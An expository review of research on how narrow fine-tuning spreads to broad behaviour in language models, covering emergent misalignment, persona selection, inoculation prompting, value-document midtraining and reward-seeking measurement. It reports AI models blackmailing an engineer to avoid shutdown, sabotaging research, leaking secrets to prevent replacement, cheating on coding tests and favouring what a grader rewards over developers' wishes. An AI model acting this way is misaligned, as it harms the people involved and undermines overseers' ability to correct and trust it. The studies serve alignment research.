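Marks and colleagues explain both results with their persona selection model. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the words of many kinds of character, including real people, fictional villains and robots. Tuning then narrows down which character the assistant is. Each training example is evidence about what sort of character would give that answer. Someone who slips security flaws into code is unlikely to be a competent and honest assistant, and someone who uses old bird names probably lives in an earlier era.

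In an idealised form, this is Bayes' rule:

$$P(c \mid x, y) \propto P(c)\; P(y \mid x, c)$$

Here $c$ is a character, $x$ is the request and $y$ is the answer in the training example. Suppose that a malicious character is initially a million times less likely than an honest one, but 50 times more likely to write any given piece of insecure code (both numbers are invented). The odds are eight to one in favour of the honest character after three examples, and about six to one in favour of the malicious character after four.

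Tuning on narrow examples can make a model behave badly elsewhere without making it fully adopt a malicious character. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measured emergent misalignment of 6.6% to 7.3% in three models with 6.9 billion parameters. A model that had fully adopted such a character would presumably have scored much higher.

The formula does explain why changing the prompt can prevent most of the effect. If the user explicitly asks for insecure code, an honest assistant would write it too. The ratio then falls from 50 to about 1, so the example is no longer evidence of malice. Researchers call this method inoculation prompting. In the same three models, it reduced emergent misalignment to 0.2–0.3%.

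Wang and colleagues found more direct evidence inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into separate features, on some of GPT-4o's pretraining data. They searched its 2.1 million features for those that became more active after tuning on wrong answers, then tested which of these affected the model's conduct. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named "toxic persona", is active on quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining text. Amplifying it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and suppressing it made the tuned copies behave better.

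All this fits the elicitation claim. GPT-4o had already learned in pretraining how a villain talks, and tuning on insecure code only made it more likely to talk that way. The change was also easy to reverse, since further tuning on 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment.

The overlap claim looks weak, at least for tuning data, because advice about brakes shares almost no wording with a suggestion to rob a bank. The coverage claim also fails if only the tuning data count, but it is not ruled out if pretraining data count too, because web text and fiction contain many descriptions of criminals.

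### How far the change spreads

The persona account explains these results afterwards much better than it predicts them. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) applied the same insecure-code tuning to copies of a model saved at different points in pretraining. Some copies became more misaligned and others slightly safer, and the direction changed repeatedly as pretraining went on. What a model has learned before tuning clearly affects the result.

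The effect also varies between questions put to the same model. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activations on a question before narrow tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. This is further evidence that the spread of misalignment depends on what the model already represents.

The tuned model also behaves too inconsistently to resemble a single villainous character. In *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) wrote 175 questions on which neither ambiguity nor indifference could easily explain contradictory answers, and asked narrowly tuned models each one several times. The models often contradicted themselves, and some were confused about their own identity.

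*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that tuning on insecure code both makes bad characters more likely and damages the model's ability to keep characters apart. When asked to play a range of characters, models tuned on insecure code had internal activations that varied in fewer ways than those of the original models or of copies tuned on secure code. If the proposal is right, the strange conduct results partly from damage and only partly from the model selecting a character it learned in pretraining.

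### Prompts that confine the effect

A model can learn to show a behaviour only after a prompt used throughout training, so a low rate of misalignment under a different prompt need not mean that the bad conduct failed to spread. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* found that even replacing one neutral system prompt with another reduced the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. When the training data was bad medical advice, an irrelevant prompt that cast the model as a chess player partly suppressed the misalignment.

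A mismatch between training and test prompts can make narrow training look safer than it is. It can also exaggerate the benefits of inoculation prompting, which by design uses a prompt in training that is absent from the test. Part of the apparent protection may come from this mismatch and would disappear in conversations that resemble the training examples. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* checked for this with placebo prompts. Prompts that asked for the bad conduct reduced misalignment more than the placebos did, and some of the protection remained when the same prompt was present in the test, so the mismatch cannot account for the whole effect.

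Suppressed conduct can return when a later prompt contains cues from training. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* found that prompts were more likely to bring the conduct back if they produced internal activations like those the training prompt had produced. Similarity of text was an incomplete predictor, and two prompts can produce similar activations without sharing many words.

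Distance in meaning seems to matter more for political opinions. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models tuned on liberal or conservative conversations. The models' stated views changed most on direct political questions and changed less as the questions moved further away in meaning. The tuning still affected results on a separate task designed to detect gender bias.

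The study also trained models on documents that presented claims about factory farming, the gig economy and unnecessary medical treatment as facts. This training changed the attitudes the models expressed when asked about these topics directly, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behaviour in other tasks.

The coverage claim predicts a gradual decline with distance in meaning, whereas insecure code seems very far in meaning from a wish to rule the world. The difference may arise because a malicious character would behave unlike an ordinary assistant on almost every subject, while a conservative one would differ only on some. No experiment has compared the two kinds of training directly.

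### Training on the test scenario and on advice

The same mechanism might also spread good conduct. Anthropic had a practical reason to find out, because its Claude 4 models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional scenarios where they worked as autonomous agents. In some of these, the model sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace Claude 4's misconduct as an agent largely to a failure of generalisation. Most of the model's alignment training was ordinary RLHF on chats, with no examples of tool use. That had been enough for models used mainly for conversation, but the good conduct did not carry over reliably to agents. The researchers suggest that when the training offers too little guidance, the model falls back on what pretraining text leads it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story. In one scenario,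 misconduct was more common when the AI had a name other than Claude.

The team tried to remedy this by training on similar scenarios. They used Claude to generate tens of thousands in which an assistant with a strong goal could achieve it by unethical means. Supervised tuning on about 10,000 responses that avoided those means had surprisingly little effect. The team then generated new responses with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and respect established rules, and removed those instructions before training. The new responses were more likely to discuss why the unethical option was wrong.

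In a third dataset, which was much less like the test, a user faced the dilemma and asked for advice, and the assistant had no tools and no stake in the outcome. The rates below are averages over scenarios involving blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned responses |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, good actions only | 30 million | 15% |
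| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | About 29 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more data | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice therefore worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like scenarios, with about one twenty-eighth of the data. It also transferred better. Training on test-like scenarios did not reduce misconduct in a separate automated assessment covering a wider range of situations, whereas the model trained on advice scored best overall for misaligned behaviour on an older version of that assessment.

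Anthropic's released models show a similar contrast. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios resembling a blackmail test, and it almost never committed blackmail in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the test-like scenarios. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the controlled experiments.

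Using dissimilar data was not enough by itself to reduce misalignment much. The last step in preparing the advice was to have Claude rewrite each response to agree more closely with its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have. Without that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, hardly better than with no additional training. The reasoning in the responses evidently mattered a great deal, for the advice as well as for the test-like scenarios.

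These results are strong evidence against the overlap claim, because a chat about a friend's copyright dispute shares little wording with a sequence of emails and tool calls. The results are easier to reconcile with the coverage claim. Although the assistant's role and the format differ, the subject is similar, since the advice also concerns people who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking rules or evading oversight.

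Small changes in format also helped. Anthropic took existing training conversations about harmful requests, which had no tools, and added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts. Although the tools were never useful for answering the request, reinforcement learning on a mixture that included these conversations improved conduct in the agent scenarios faster than training on the plain chats alone. The improvement was small, but it suggests that some of the original failure occurred because the presence of tools kept the model's chat training from carrying over.

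### Explaining the examples in advance

Developers can also influence what a model learns from examples by first training it on documents about its intended values, as Li, Wichers and colleagues did in *Model Spec Midtraining* (2026).

The simplest experiment used preferences about cheese. Two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B were first trained on different sets of documents. One set attributed a preference for cream cheese over Brie to a belief that things should be affordable, and the other attributed it to a liking for American culture. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since only the documents differed, they must account for these different results.

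The mechanism resembles the one in an experiment by Berglund and colleagues (2023) that Marks and colleagues describe. The experiment trained a model on many differently worded statements that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The model answered in German when told to respond as Pangolin, although its training contained no examples of Pangolin doing so.

Li and colleagues next applied the method to agents that could prevent their own replacement, for example by leaking company secrets. The documents explained why fear of termination can distort judgement and why good ends do not justify harmful means. The later examples were ordinary single-turn conversations without tools.

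| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before alignment training | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The figures are rates of misaligned conduct. Neither the documents nor the conversations alone came close to the combined result. However, with enough conversations that included written reasoning, Qwen3-32B did almost as well without the documents. Explaining the values may therefore only reduce the number of examples needed to get the same result.

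Li and colleagues also compared documents that only stated five rules with documents that explained the reasons for them. After training on rules alone, Qwen2.5-32B reinterpreted its safety policies to justify harmful actions in 20% of cases. With explanations, the figure fell to 2%. Adding detailed sub-rules of the same total length reduced it to 12%, so both additions helped, but the explanations helped more.

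Google DeepMind adapted these methods for Gemini 3 Flash and tested the results in four unfamiliar settings. In one, the model played a therapist whose client tried to get it to confirm a series of delusions. Supervised tuning on conversations that demonstrated the desired traits improved conduct in all four settings, and training on documents improved it in most. The documents were hard to get right, and for many weeks training on them mainly damaged the model's other abilities.

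The team also saw surface habits spread along with the traits. When they tried to teach the model to ask for clarification of vague requests, it began asking for clarification of every request, even "What is 1+1?" Each training example was reasonable, but too many of them contained a clarifying question. The same failure occurred in the language-tag experiments, where a rule that should have depended on the situation became a fixed habit.

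### When documents did not help

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found much less transfer. The experiment used a model about the size of o4-mini and roughly 230,000 documents, mostly stories and articles about AIs facing a choice. One copy of the model trained on documents in which the AI behaved well, and another trained on documents in which it behaved badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which used checkable rewards and included no safety training.

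The results depended on how far the test was from the documents:

- On multiple-choice questions about similar stories, the copies came out in the expected order, with the good documents best and the bad ones worst.
- In chat tests, the copies trained on good and bad documents usually scored about the same.
- In tests of agents, the average scores of all three copies were not significantly different.

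On one broad chat test, the copy trained on documents in which AIs behave badly did better than the one trained on documents in which they behave well. OpenAI suggests that either set may have made alignment more salient to the model, which would matter more than how the AIs behaved.

This conflicts with Li and colleagues' results less than it appears to, because they too found that documents alone did little, and OpenAI's models received no examples of good conduct after the documents. Also, OpenAI's documents described particular choices, while Li and colleagues' explained general values.

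Kutasov and colleagues reduced blackmail from 65% to 19% by training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs, followed only by general chat data. In their experiments, the benefit also persisted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness. But blackmail was one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good documents had a clear advantage over its bad ones. Stories about AIs may affect results on the blackmail test more readily than on other tests, which would make it a poor guide to how far the effect spreads.

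### Rewarding good judgement in one field

Reinforcement learning can reward good conduct directly. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) wrote realistic conversations that called for traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about irreversible harm. For example, a user might ask for a confirmed account of an explosion when the only sources were videos and activists' statements. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

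Researchers replaced 5% of the data in an OpenAI reinforcement learning run with these conversations and compared the resulting model with one trained on the usual data alone, using the same amount of computation. The new model did better on 44 of 53 independently built tests, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty of the improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

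A stricter experiment used only conversations about health and tested the model on other subjects. It improved on 17 of 19 tests, including these:

| Test (higher is better) | Usual training | With 5% health conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Not cheating on impossible coding tasks | 13.6% | 40.0% |
| Avoiding deception in written reasoning | 59.5% | 66.3% |
| Questions about the model's goals and values | 94.0% | 98.3% |
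| General misalignment | 84.0% | 87.7% |

The last difference could easily be due to chance. The coding result is the most striking, because a model that learned to correct itself about medicine also became less likely to cheat at programming. The two tasks differ in wording and subject, so overlap between them cannot explain the transfer.

Another control used the same varied conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. That model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative tests, while the one rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The improvement therefore came from the reward rather than the subject matter of the conversations. Reinforcement learning extended good conduct to new subjects, but only when the reward measured the traits.

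The model also refused more often, in 23.9% of responses on the alignment tests compared with 13.2% for the model given the usual training. In everyday chats, the refusal rate rose from 1.5% to 2.7%. Refusals do not explain most of the improvement, since the model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only cases where neither model refused.

The model might instead have learned to recognise tests. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real conversations, which would be harder to recognise as tests, and the model improved on 14 of them. But the average gain there was only 3.6 points, so performance on artificial tests may exaggerate the benefit for users.

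Good conduct was also harder to remove after the trait training. The researchers tuned two models on bad medical advice, one that had received the trait training and one that had received no reinforcement learning. On questions about the model's goals and values, the first model's score fell by 7 points and the second's by 46. The comparison did not include a model that had received only the usual reinforcement learning, so any large amount of reinforcement learning might provide this protection.

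Jagadeesh and colleagues are unsure how far these tests count as out of distribution. A coding task, a medical question and a test of deception may all require the same tendency towards honesty, even though they look different. If so, the training covered the relevant trait, and only the settings were new. The coverage claim can explain this result by counting honesty as content that the training and the tests share, but the more abstract that content becomes, the less the claim limits what a model can do.

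### Pleasing the grader

During training, a model that behaves well to satisfy its grader is indistinguishable from one that behaves well for the intended reasons. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguish these cases in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* by training two copies of a model on invented documents that give the copies opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards.

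Their basic test uses a choice of programming style. In Python, a programmer can often replace a loop with a shorter expression called a list comprehension. One copy reads documents stating that the grader rewards comprehensions while the developers prefer loops, and the other reads the reverse. The researchers then measure the gap

$$\text{gap} = \mathrm{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \mathrm{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

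where $f$ is a feature such as comprehensions and $\mathrm{rate}_f$ is how often it appears. The terms in brackets are the beliefs: $G_f$ means the grader rewards the feature, and $D_{\neg f}$ means the developers prefer its opposite. If the first copy used comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 20%, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed the developers instead would have a negative gap.

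Højmark and colleagues applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and developers, the gap stayed fairly small, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

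The pattern also appeared in one test of honesty, where the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then found that it could not finish the task without it. A late version's decision to keep the promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or finishing the task, while this belief made little difference for an early version.

To check the method, the researchers measured a model that others had trained to exploit flaws in grading. Its gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model, so the method responds to the tendency it is meant to detect.

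Here the model generalised a policy of doing whatever earns a high score, which applies to any subject and any wording. A model with this policy could do very well on unfamiliar tests and then fail when it infers that no one is grading, or that the grader wants something else. The good scores after trait training don't rule this out, because graders rewarded those traits too. But the o3 run trained capabilities and included no safety training, so it doesn't show how strong the tendency is in a finished chat model.

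### Stated judgement and action

Many tests of conduct ask a model what it would do or what it values. Training can improve the answers without changing the conduct to match. Google DeepMind's early models could list the traits from their training documents before they reliably showed those traits in conversation. Training on OpenAI's documents affected how a model answered a multiple-choice question about an AI's dilemma, but had no consistent effect on what the model did as an agent.

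In Kutasov and colleagues' experiments, models that recalled the constitution better also tended to blackmail less. However, models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5.
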